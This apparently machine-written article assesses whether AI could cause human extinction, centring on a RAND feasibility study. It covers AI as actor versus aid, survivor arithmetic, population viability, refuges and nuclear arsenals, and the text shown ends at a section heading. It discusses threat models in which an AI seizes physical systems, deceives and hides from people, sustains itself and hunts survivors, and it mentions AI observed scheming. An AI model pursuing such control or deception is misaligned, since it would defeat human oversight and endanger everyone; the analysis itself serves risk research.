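# Could AI Cause Human Extinction? Comparing the Feasibility of AI-Enabled Pathways with Nuclear Weapons, Pathogens and Geoengineering

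## The question and how researchers test it

The risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, acting on their own or used by people, could wipe out humanity. For a long time, the idea appeared mostly in science fiction and a small specialist literature. It reached a much wider public in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, lists among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable systems, as well as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates.

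*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that others should take the warning seriously because many of the people who signed it are leading experts who work outside the industry. That is a fair reason to investigate, but people can sign a warning without explaining how extinction would happen, and the experts do not share an explanation. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023), a group that includes prominent AI scientists, also warned of extreme risks and noted that researchers did not agree on exactly how such risks arise.

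Some people have also taken the word "alongside" to mean that the risks are comparable. *Extinction from AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, presents the statement as a warning of a risk "on par with nuclear war". The signatories asked only for a place on the same list of priorities, and left open whether the odds, death tolls or mechanisms are comparable. They also used the word "extinction" only for AI, and described pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale" risks. That wording may be appropriate, since *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the possible causes, finds it unclear how plausible it is that nuclear war or pandemics could cause extinction.

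The list is also odd because nuclear weapons kill by blast, fire and radiation, and pathogens kill by infection, but AI is software, which can kill people only through something physical, such as a missile, a laboratory, a chemical plant or a person who follows instructions. If an AI system designed a virus that killed everyone, the event would count as both a pandemic and extinction from AI. The useful question would then be how much AI had added to a danger that already existed.

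Researchers can therefore test the claim by taking the technologies that people already fear as threats to the species, working out the worst they could physically do, and then asking what an AI system could contribute. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war, did this in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report examines whether particular pathways are feasible. A pathway is a sequence of events that leads from a first act to extinction by a named physical means. It is feasible if an actor with stated capabilities could complete it, regardless of how likely anyone is to try.

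### What counts as extinction

Extinction means that every human dies, or that too few survive for the species to recover. Some forecasting studies set the threshold at 5,000 people. Similarly, RAND physical scientist Michael Vermeer says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a stricter definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, under which extinction is complete only when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. They treat a population that is alive but can no longer reproduce as a separate condition, and say that anyone who calls it extinction must give a biological argument connecting the two.

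A global catastrophe is worldwide harm that humanity survives. A war that killed seven in every eight people would be one, because about a billion people would still be alive.

Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting subjugation. *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* gives a typical academic definition, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent totalitarian world government alongside extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki add a case without an acute disaster, in which people hand over more and more consequential decisions to AI systems until they have no realistic way of taking them back, though they could be healthy and rich throughout.

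People use the terms for these risks inconsistently, which causes confusion. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a RAND report that followed from the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, use "existential risk" for human extinction alone. People in the AI industry share their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on this scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction while others include lesser outcomes. Two people who give estimates of 10% and 1% may therefore differ only in which outcomes they count.

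Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose extinction, the narrowest and hardest endpoint, because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. Discussing global catastrophes in general involves a lot of speculation about what would count as one. Vermeer's team also chose extinction and left out societal collapse, because they wanted to take the word "extinction" literally.

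A pathway can fail the test for extinction and still kill several billion people, so finding that it is unlikely to cause extinction doesn't mean it is safe. Using extinction as the test also raises the burden of proof for people who claim the danger. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, anyone arguing that extinction could happen must explain both how extreme harm would begin and why intervention, survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail, for populations living in very different places and circumstances.

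### AI as actor and AI as aid

An AI system can contribute to a disaster in two ways. It may be the actor, pursuing the harmful outcome itself, or an aid, helping people do the harm or making their errors more likely. Much of the literature makes a similar distinction. Russell and colleagues list malicious uses of AI separately from an irreversible loss of human control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) separates failure to control powerful systems from misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that hold power over them.

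The distinction changes what a researcher has to show. When AI is an aid, people supply the motive, the physical labor and the electricity. Researchers then need to measure uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. They can do this with existing systems by giving some people the tool and withholding it from others. Such a scenario is weakest in its reliance on people, because most groups that want to do terrible damage also want to survive it, or want somebody to, and a plan to kill everyone needs members who want nobody to survive.

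When AI is the actor, other difficulties replace that one. Researchers must explain how a system came to have the goal, gained access to the physical world, and kept running once the people who maintain power stations and data centres were dying. None of this requires the machine to be conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system may seek resources or freedom from interference because they help with some other task, but add that not every capable system will necessarily do so.

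Real sequences of events could combine the two. A government might put an AI model in a chain of command for ordinary military reasons, and the model's mistakes might then start an unintended war, which would be a case of AI aiding human error. The same installation could also give an AI system with its own aims access to the chain of command. Human misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, so even perfect control of AI systems would not prevent it.

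### RAND's design

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. He wrote in Scientific American that they came to the subject as sceptics. They set out to disprove their starting hypothesis, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They had reasoned that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe them out with any tool it might hypothetically have.

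A single scenario that held up would have disproved the hypothesis that no such scenario exists, and the team would have had to accept that AI might pose a real extinction risk. Failing to find one proves much less, because it shows only that three researchers found none where they chose to look. How strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on how widely they searched.

Because the hypothesis uses the word "conclusively", a scenario that seems possible but that nobody can confirm does not refute it. The team reached roughly this result for pathogens. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes passages from the report in which the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. Someone who started from the opposite hypothesis, that AI is an extinction threat until somebody demonstrates otherwise,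 would see the same unresolved case as bad news. RAND's starting point puts the burden of proof on the people who claim the danger, which is ordinary practice in science. It is less obviously right in safety engineering, where the builder of a bridge has to show that it will stand.

The team examined nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, three threats that people commonly regard as existential. For climate change, the team focused on malicious geoengineering, the deliberate release of industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, because they judged that ordinary warming would not cause human extinction even if AI accelerated it.

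RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) describes a study of six hazards: nuclear war, pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, and AI. The study treated AI as a separate hazard, much as the 2023 statement did. RAND's 2025 project instead treated AI as a possible cause of three of the others, which fits better with the fact that AI can kill people only through some other means.

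Familiar technologies are attractive to study because researchers can make calculations from known facts. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads, and physicists know how strongly a given gas traps heat and how long it stays in the air. These facts don't depend on what AI will look like in twenty years. Vermeer contrasts this approach with the claim that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would almost certainly destroy humanity with some novel technology such as nanotechnology. Researchers can't check the yield of a weapon that hasn't been invented. The drawback of studying only three familiar technologies is that the results don't show whether a fourth could cause extinction. Critics have also objected to the order of events. In the discussion around *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, they argue that an AI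 which had already gained control over people could kill them at leisure and with simple means.

The team then assumed, for the sake of argument, that an AI system would try to kill everyone, and asked only whether it could succeed. This choice, more than any other, sets its work apart from the rest of the debate. The goals of future AI systems are probably the most disputed matter in the field, and setting them aside let the researchers concentrate on physics, biology and logistics, where disagreements might be resolved.

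After working through the scenarios, the team returned to the question of motive. It concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, so it included an objective to cause extinction in its list of capabilities an AI would need. The others were control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide from them, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The team judged that an AI lacking any of these would fail to cause extinction.

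Necessary conditions are useful to a government even when nobody knows the odds of the whole sequence, because people can watch for each condition and block it. Vermeer already sees partial signs of these conditions. Developers are trying to build more autonomous systems, and they have observed AI that can scheme and deceive. However, the team derived the list from three scenarios, and a different route to extinction might need less.

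The results on heating expose a weakness in the study's design. The Sociable quotes the team as calling that scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but also as admitting that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". Because the hypothesis was about AI, showing that certain gases could make the planet uninhabitable is only half of the case. The other half is showing what an AI system would contribute that a determined group of people could not. Treating the technologies one at a time is a similar weakness. The team concedes that a capable adversary would realistically combine them, for instance by aiming nuclear weapons at the population centres that a pathogen had spared.

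### Why the team avoided probabilities

Most public debate about AI and extinction relies on probability estimates. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but that his team doubted such predictions were useful for making policy or reducing risk.

There are decent grounds for the doubt. People are bad at estimating the chances of rare or unprecedented events, a point which Critch and Krueger take over from earlier work on extinction risk. Their own treatment of natural causes shows how quickly the data run out. They apply Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating how likely an event is on the next trial when it has happened *s* times in *n* trials:

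(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

No natural event has caused human extinction in the last 100 centuries, so *s* is 0, *n* is 100, and the estimate for the coming century is 1/102, or about 1%. Critch and Krueger call the calculation naive and treat the result as an upper figure. There have been no past centuries with AI that outperforms people at everything, so for such systems the formula gives 1/2. Nobody should believe that number, because it is the formula's starting value before any evidence. A forecaster who offers 5% instead is relying on judgement, which may be good, but there is no record to check it against. Axios likewise says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

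The endpoint is also unclear in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers cited by Critch and Krueger. The median answer was a 5% probability of a long-run outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction is only an example in that description, so the estimate may include other outcomes that respondents considered extremely bad.

Even a well-founded estimate of 5% would give a health ministry or an arms-control agency little to act on. A list of the steps an attacker must complete gives them more. But somebody has to decide how much money and inconvenience it is worth to reduce the danger, and a verdict of "hard, though possible" does not help much with that. By refusing to forecast, the team avoided a bad number but left that decision without a probability to inform it.

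### From a first act to the last survivor

A feasibility test needs some account of what has to go wrong between the first act and the last death. Three Oxford researchers supplied a general one in 2020. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the process into three stages and match each with the defence that normally stops it. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps one that has started from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from reaching everyone, thanks to people who live in isolation, who have years of food in store, or who happen to be on a submarine. To end the species a hazard has to get past all three. The probability *p* that it does so within some period, say by 2100, is

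*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started, and *e* is the probability that it ends in extinction, given that it has become global. In the notation of probability theory, with the upright bar standing for "given":

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(global | catastrophe) × P(extinction | global)

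The multiplication is valid even if the stages are not independent, because each stage can occur only if the one before it has. Extinction requires a global catastrophe, which requires a start. But *g* and *e* must describe the world after the earlier defences have failed, not today's world.

A hypothetical example shows how the last factor can outweigh the others. Suppose a hazard has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, a 50% chance of going global if it does, and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone after that. The table shows the resulting risk of extinction, then the risk under different assumptions about AI's role.

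| Invented case | *c* | *g* | *e* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard without AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI as aid doubles the chance of a start | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 in 10,000 |
| AI as actor pursues the survivors | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |

In the first row, the chance of a global catastrophe is 10%, but the chance of extinction, *p*, is only 0.01%. *p* is this low mainly because the last stage has a probability, *e*, of only one in a thousand. Even if the hazard were certain to start and become global, *p* could not exceed *e*.

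Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, so the final stage has no special status in the arithmetic. It matters so much here because its factor, *e*, is tiny and nobody knows it well. An error of a few percentage points in *c* hardly changes *p*, but mistaking 0.1 for 0.001 in *e* changes it a hundredfold.

AI might differ in kind from older hazards in the bottom row of the table, agency risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort extinction risks by how they could kill everyone. Some would be everywhere people could be, like a deadly gamma-ray burst. Some travel with people, as a pandemic does. Some ruin the habitat, for example by stopping agriculture for many years, and some destroy an ability that society needs in the long run, so that a later, milder disaster destroys it. In agency risk, somebody deliberately sets out to reach everyone. A hazard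 will hardly ever reach the last isolated community by chance alone, but an agent can look for that community and anticipate its plans for survival.

Their example of agency risk, which they acknowledge is speculative, is an AI agent that emerges from unforeseen rapid learning and kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. The example still shows why AI as an actor should be treated separately from AI as an aid. An aid mostly makes it easier for a catastrophe to start or spread, while an actor could also intervene at the stage that has protected the species so far.

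The same physical means can lead to extinction in different ways. In one of their nuclear cases, a faulty early-warning system sets off an accidental war, soot in the upper atmosphere cools the planet, and harvests fail for so long that no one survives. In another, a conventional war escalates to nuclear war and some people survive, but civilisation never recovers, and centuries later their descendants die in a disaster that an advanced society would have avoided easily. A single value of *e* for "nuclear war" would have to cover both cases.

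The authors acknowledge that their simplified model leaves out interactions between defences, which can raise or lower the risk. Travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease, but may also slow research on the treatment that would make it survivable. Two catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. The interactions could be strong with AI, because a system that deliberately started a catastrophe might then disrupt communications or the search for a cure.

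Sienicki and Sienicki prefer a longer chain, which runs from a hazardous AI-mediated process to consequential real-world effects, large-scale propagation, failed intervention, civilisation-scale catastrophe, failed recovery and finally the existential outcome. They attach no numbers and warn that some transitions may happen together, but they reasonably want separate evidence for each one. Evidence is much easier to get for the early steps, where researchers can run experiments on existing systems, than for the final outcome, which has never happened. A laboratory demonstration of what a model can do can inform the estimate of *c* but barely changes the estimate of *e*.

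RAND's project fits this scheme fairly well. The team assumed that an adversary would try, did not estimate *c*, and asked whether the later factors, above all *e*, could be above zero. If any factor is definitely zero, the pathway cannot lead to extinction, however likely the other stages are. But a feasibility test cannot distinguish a probability of one in two from one in a billion.

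## Why killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone

To end the species, weapons, disease or heat would have to reach nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, who live in rainforests, deserts and the Arctic as well as in cities. A cause that had already killed most people would still have to reach survivors in all of these places.

### Counting the survivors

If a catastrophe kills a share *m* of *N* people, then *N* × (1 − *m*) remain. With *N* at 8.3 billion, this gives:

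| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, roughly the population of San Francisco. Vermeer makes the same point in Scientific American about a hypothetical pathogen of that lethality. To reduce the population to 5,000, the threshold for extinction in some forecasting studies, the catastrophe would also have to kill 99.4% of those survivors.

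Each extra nine in the percentage killed, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means killing nine out of ten of the remaining survivors. These survivors are also harder to kill than the average person, because whatever protected them the first time (distance, stored food, an unusual immune system) probably still does.

A cause can also fail to kill everyone because it doesn't reach everyone, however deadly it is to those it reaches. A disease that killed every person it infected, but infected only 99% of humanity, would leave 83 million people alive. This is why Vermeer considers self-isolating communities the key limitation on his pathogen scenario.

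### Isolated groups

Suppose that 100 groups of people live cut off from everyone else, and that a hazard reaches each group with probability 0.99. Suppose also that the groups' fates are independent, so that reaching one group makes it no more likely that the hazard reaches another. The probability that it reaches all of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If a hazard had a 99% chance of reaching each group of people, independently of the others, it would still miss at least one of 100 groups 63% of the time. With 1,000 groups, it would reach them all only about once in 23,000 tries.

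Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, made a similar calculation for 8 million survivors. She gave every group a 99% chance of dying out and varied only the size of the groups. The chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000 with 800 groups of 10,000 people, 45% with 80 groups of 100,000, and 92% with eight groups of a million. Extinction is therefore much less likely if the survivors are split into many small groups, as long as a small group is no more likely to die out than a large one. Rodriguez doubts that a group of 100,000 would face a 99% chance of dying out, because that would require practically everyone in it to fail to find a way to survive.

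She also warns that her method underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. The effect can be large. Suppose nobody knows which of two hazards is coming. There is a 90% chance that it is one that reaches every group without fail, and a 10% chance that it is one that reaches each group with probability 0.9. The chance for any single group is still 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. But the chance for all 100 groups is now

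0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^100 ≈ 0.90

If all the groups shared a single fate, it would be 0.99. So we can't infer much about extinction from how likely a hazard is to reach one group unless we also know whether the same thing would doom the others. Extreme heating of the whole planet could link their fates closely, because remote valleys and cities share the same atmosphere. Most catastrophes would affect places more unevenly. Rodriguez finds it extremely difficult to think of one that would do the same damage everywhere, and gives the example of a nuclear winter that ruins farming in the Northern Hemisphere but spares parts of the Southern.

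A deliberate pursuer can also undermine the calculation by searching again. If a first search finds each of the 100 groups with probability 0.99, and a second is just as likely to find each group the first one missed, each group's chance of escaping both is 1 in 10,000. The probability of finding all 100 rises from 37% to 99%. The 99% figure is generous to the pursuer, since a group that escaped the first search because it lives in a deep mine may escape the second for the same reason.

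However, even a poor search can succeed if it continues for long enough. A group with a 5% chance of being found each year has a 99.4% chance of being found within a century. An AI in lasting control would therefore not need to search quickly, as the Existential Risk Observatory argued in its LessWrong reply to RAND, provided that the AI could keep itself running.

### How few people are enough

Conservation biologists have studied how small a population can get before bad luck is likely to drive it extinct. A small population can start to decline after a harsh winter, a run of male births or a build-up of harmful genes through inbreeding, any of which a large population would withstand. The minimum viable population is the smallest population with a stated chance of surviving for a stated time, so an estimate means little unless it gives both the chance and the time.

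*Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) converted published estimates of the minimum viable population for 212 species to one standard, a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. Forty human generations would take about a thousand years. The median was 4,169 individuals across all species and 3,876 for mammals. An earlier paper, *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (Brook, Traill and Bradshaw), used a looser standard, a 90% chance of lasting 100 years, and found a median of 1,377 across 1,198 species.

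The equation that Traill and colleagues used for their conversion gives an idea of how much the standard matters:

| Change to the standard or the model | Multiplies the estimate by about |
|---|---|
| From a 90% to a 99% chance of lasting | 8.6 |
| From 4 to 40 generations | 2.7 |
| Including damage from inbreeding | 3.4 |
| Including random catastrophes | 1.5 |

Together, these changes multiply an estimate by roughly 120, so an estimate of 50 individuals under the easier conditions would become about 6,000 under the harder ones. This is only a rough guide, because the factors in the equation explained just 6% of the variation between published estimates. The team also found that body weight, generation length and fertility hardly helped to predict a species' minimum, so nobody can work out the human minimum from such traits.

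An old rule of thumb from genetics is that a population needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid the worst of inbreeding in the short run, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long run. In 2014, conservation geneticists proposed doubling both numbers. These numbers refer to effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. In wild species, the effective size is often around a tenth of the number of living animals, so an effective size of 500 may require about 5,000 animals.

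Falling below these figures does not make extinction inevitable. Steve Beissinger of the University of California at Berkeley and other critics have objected to some of the ways conservationists use them, arguing, for example, that the data did not justify spending less on species with fewer than 5,000 members. *Not magic, but necessary* defends the figures in reply.

For humans, Rodriguez uses a much lower minimum of 100 to 1,000 people, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. She adds that falling below this minimum would not make extinction inevitable, and cites the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population grew quickly. This is decent evidence that people can survive a genetic bottleneck, but weaker evidence that 350 people could survive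 alone in a ruined world, because these founders lived among much larger populations, with farms and markets around them.

The concept of a minimum viable population rests on two assumptions that may not hold after a catastrophe. The first is that the population has stopped collapsing. Traill and colleagues describe their measure as suitable for populations that have shrunk to a small size and then stabilised, but survivors of a disaster might still face failing harvests or a spreading disease. The second is that the members can meet and have children together. Fifty bands of 100 people who never meet do not function as a population of 5,000, so the scattering that makes people hard to kill could also leave each band too small to last. Rodriguez roughly calculated that bands below the minimum could probably find each other by crossing distances about as large as England or Wales. She is less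 sure they would want to, since fear of infection might keep them apart.

### The disputed bottleneck

The estimates in the thousands would look too cautious if our ancestors had once survived in far smaller numbers. In 2023, a team led by the computational biologist Wangjie Hu claimed that they had, based on the genomes of more than 3,150 living people. In a small population, two copies of a gene are likely to share a recent ancestor, so a long period of small numbers leaves a pattern in the DNA of later generations. Working backwards from that pattern, the team concluded that the ancestral population fell from about 98,000 breeding individuals to fewer than 1,280 and stayed that small for 117,000 years (The New York Times, 2023). The drop began around 930,000 years ago.

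There is little independent evidence to check this against. *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, a commentary by Ashton and Stringer published alongside the study in *Science*, notes that fossils and tools from the period are relatively sparse and that the period is too long ago for scientists to recover ancient DNA. Ashton and Stringer also thought that humans were probably widespread at the time. Popular Archaeology quotes their conclusion that whatever caused the bottleneck must have had limited or short-lived effects on the other human populations.

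Cousins and Durvasula (2025) later challenged the genetic analysis itself. *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* found that a model with no bottleneck fitted the data better than Hu's model. An earlier paper, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, had suggested a milder fall in population, from 100,000 to 10,000, around 980,000 years ago. But that paper assumed both population sizes and calculated only the date. Researchers also once thought that the Toba supervolcano had almost wiped out humans 74,000 years ago, but *Extinction of the human species* calls this unlikely.

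Even if the bottleneck was real, it would be only one case, and a biased one, because geneticists can study only the populations that left descendants. If ten others shrank to the same size and died out, no living person carries evidence of them. These ancestors were also skilled foragers who had never depended on anything else.

### Islands and other refuges

Whether enough people would survive depends partly on where they are. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states by how well they could preserve humanity through a catastrophic disease. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, by the same researchers, reported that islands did relatively well during COVID-19 but that even the best candidates had lasting weaknesses.

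Boyd and Wilson then looked at a sudden loss of sunlight, which could follow a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. They reduced estimates of each country's food production by the crop losses from a climate model, then checked whether the country could still supply 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, enough to survive without losing weight. In the most severe case, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, only five of 38 island nations could: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Boyd and Wilson estimated that Australia would still produce about 9,500 kilocalories per person per day, enough to feed 85 million people besides its own population. These figures come from their preprint, and peer review changed some of them slightly.

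If the model is roughly right, Australia alone would keep the number of survivors thousands of times above 5,000. The calculation assumes that farms still get fuel and that people share food fairly. Boyd and Wilson examined New Zealand more closely. It relies on imported fuel and on machine parts that it can't make, and they think it could return to something like eighteenth-century farming if trade stopped. That would be a terrible loss, but people have survived on that kind of farming before, and they consider extinction from the direct effects of such a disaster unlikely.

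A place that is safe from one hazard may not be safe from another. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, cyberattacks and other threats to infrastructure, and found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but even it would need trade and cooperation to continue. The researchers present these results as illustrations rather than a ranking, because they compared countries mainly by counting how often each came up in the literature or fitted its list of helpful features.

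All of these places also depend on the Earth's surface staying habitable. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, argue that the best protection would come from refuges that don't depend on the surface, either underground or in space. Their occupants would have to produce their own food and deal with their own waste. A well-known refuge would also offer less protection against a pursuer, because its location is public.

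### Dying out later

We can't tell from a head count taken just after a catastrophe whether the survivors will last. Rodriguez considers a case in which 99.99% of people die, leaving about 800,000 survivors with ruined infrastructure and a temporarily changed climate. She thinks their extinction within a generation or so is fairly unlikely, because leftover supplies would give them a year to a decade to learn how to feed themselves, and because many subsistence farmers already know how.

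Her evidence also shows how hard that learning could be. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, fit and well supplied, died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez expects natural shocks to cut the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades. She also thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when a catastrophe leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people, even before allowing for a damaged climate. On that view, a threshold of 5,000 is too low for judging whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction, because a population several times larger might already be dying out.

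Her study also leaves out the possibility of a second disaster. RAND's team, quoted in The Sociable, writes that even a viable group of survivors could face a high risk of extinction because it "will be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". This weakens any argument that a pathway fails the test simply because it would leave a few thousand people alive.

The possibility that survivors later die out weakens the argument more the longer they stay vulnerable. If they had a 5% chance of dying out in each century, the chance that they would be gone after ten centuries would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. But if they recovered at all, they would probably not stay few for that long. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would become a million in about 530 years, and at 2% in about 270. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, gives a reason why recovery might stall, which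 is that productive societies depend on many kinds of capital that fit together, so a large disruption can reduce what people produce by far more than the damage alone would suggest.

Humans' long survival offers some reassurance about natural disasters. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 per year. For most of that time, people were few and had no industry. However, the record is for the whole genus, and every species in it except ours has died out. The review also cites a warning that the estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with modern civilisation's weak points. The estimate also can't account for whatever caused an initial catastrophe, which may still be present and cause another.

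Specialists and skilled forecasters also disagree about this last step. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used forecasts from a tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting short-term events. He estimates that, for dangers from advanced biotechnology, the specialists' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths per year as the superforecasters', but 140 times the risk of extinction. So even if the two groups agreed on the number of deaths, they would still differ sevenfold on the chance of extinction. More research might narrow that gap, but 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* says that very little exists, and that its view that humanity could recover from a very small population may be wrong.

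## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best documented of the technologies that people fear could cause human extinction. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions, so physicists know the immediate effects well, and independent analysts keep a fairly reliable count of warheads. But whether a nuclear war could cause extinction depends mostly on how the climate would respond after hundreds of cities burned, which nobody has observed.

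RAND's team reached its most reassuring conclusion about nuclear weapons, where it "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" (quoted in The Sociable). Some of those constraints are safeguards against a launch, and others are physical limits on what the weapons can do. The physical limits matter more for extinction, because if even a complete launch would leave survivors, an AI system that got past every safeguard still could not kill everyone this way.

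### The arsenals in 2026

Nine countries held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, an annual survey by Kristensen and Korda (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The country figures below come from a SIPRI summary (2026). Deployed warheads are those already with missiles or aircraft, and the military stockpile includes both deployed warheads and those in storage for potential use.

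| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

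In Scientific American, Vermeer supposes that an AI system could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. That is a generous assumption, because two thirds of them are in storage or retired, and people would first have to fetch them and fit them to missiles or aircraft. Only 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

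### Blast and fallout

If each of the world's 12,187 warheads killed everyone within 10 kilometres, which is more than most modern warheads would do, each would affect an area of about 314 square kilometres. With no overlap, the total would be 3.8 million square kilometres, or about 2.6% of the Earth's land. Far more than 2.6% of humanity could live in that area, because people are concentrated in cities, so deaths might run into the billions, but the survivors would be spread across the other 97%.

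Fallout reaches further. When a warhead explodes near the ground, it draws up soil and debris, which become radioactive and drift downwind before settling. The radiation is intense at first but fades quickly. A standard approximation for the dose rate *t* hours after the explosion is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₁ × *t*^−1.2

where *R*₁ is the rate after one hour. After seven hours the rate is about a tenth of *R*₁, after two days about a hundredth, and after two weeks about a thousandth. People who stay in a good shelter for those two weeks therefore avoid most of the dose. Longer-lived substances such as caesium-137 would remain in the soil for decades and cause cancers, but they would be much less likely to kill everyone in a region.

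Vermeer says there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the planet's usable farmland, and a rough calculation supports him. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of agricultural land, including pasture, so each warhead would have to contaminate about 3,900 square kilometres. The largest American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, had a yield of 15 megatons (15 million tonnes of TNT) and heavily contaminated about 18,000 square kilometres. Most modern strategic warheads have yields of 100 to 500 kilotons, 30 to 150 times smaller. If the contaminated area shrinks in proportion to yield, each would contaminate between 120 and 600 square kilometres, less than a sixth of the area needed.

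### How soot could cool the planet

Nuclear winter could kill people thousands of kilometres from any explosion. It starts when cities burn and their wood, plastics, fuel and asphalt produce black soot. A large enough fire carries the soot high into the atmosphere in a column of hot air. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts it further, into the stratosphere. No rain can wash it out there, so it can stay for years. Winds spread it around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops fail.

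Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from the 2017 Canadian forest fires lifting itself high into the stratosphere in this way. The observations show that self-lofting can happen without a war, but not how much soot a burning city would produce.

Researchers estimate the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, *S*, by multiplying several quantities:

*S* = *N* × *A* × *L* × *f* × *r*

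Here *N* is the number of fires, *A* the area each one burns, *L* the fuel per unit of area, *f* the share of burnt fuel that becomes soot, and *r* the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. Errors in these quantities multiply, so if researchers are wrong by a factor of two about each of *L*, *f* and *r*, their answer could be eight times too high or too low.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

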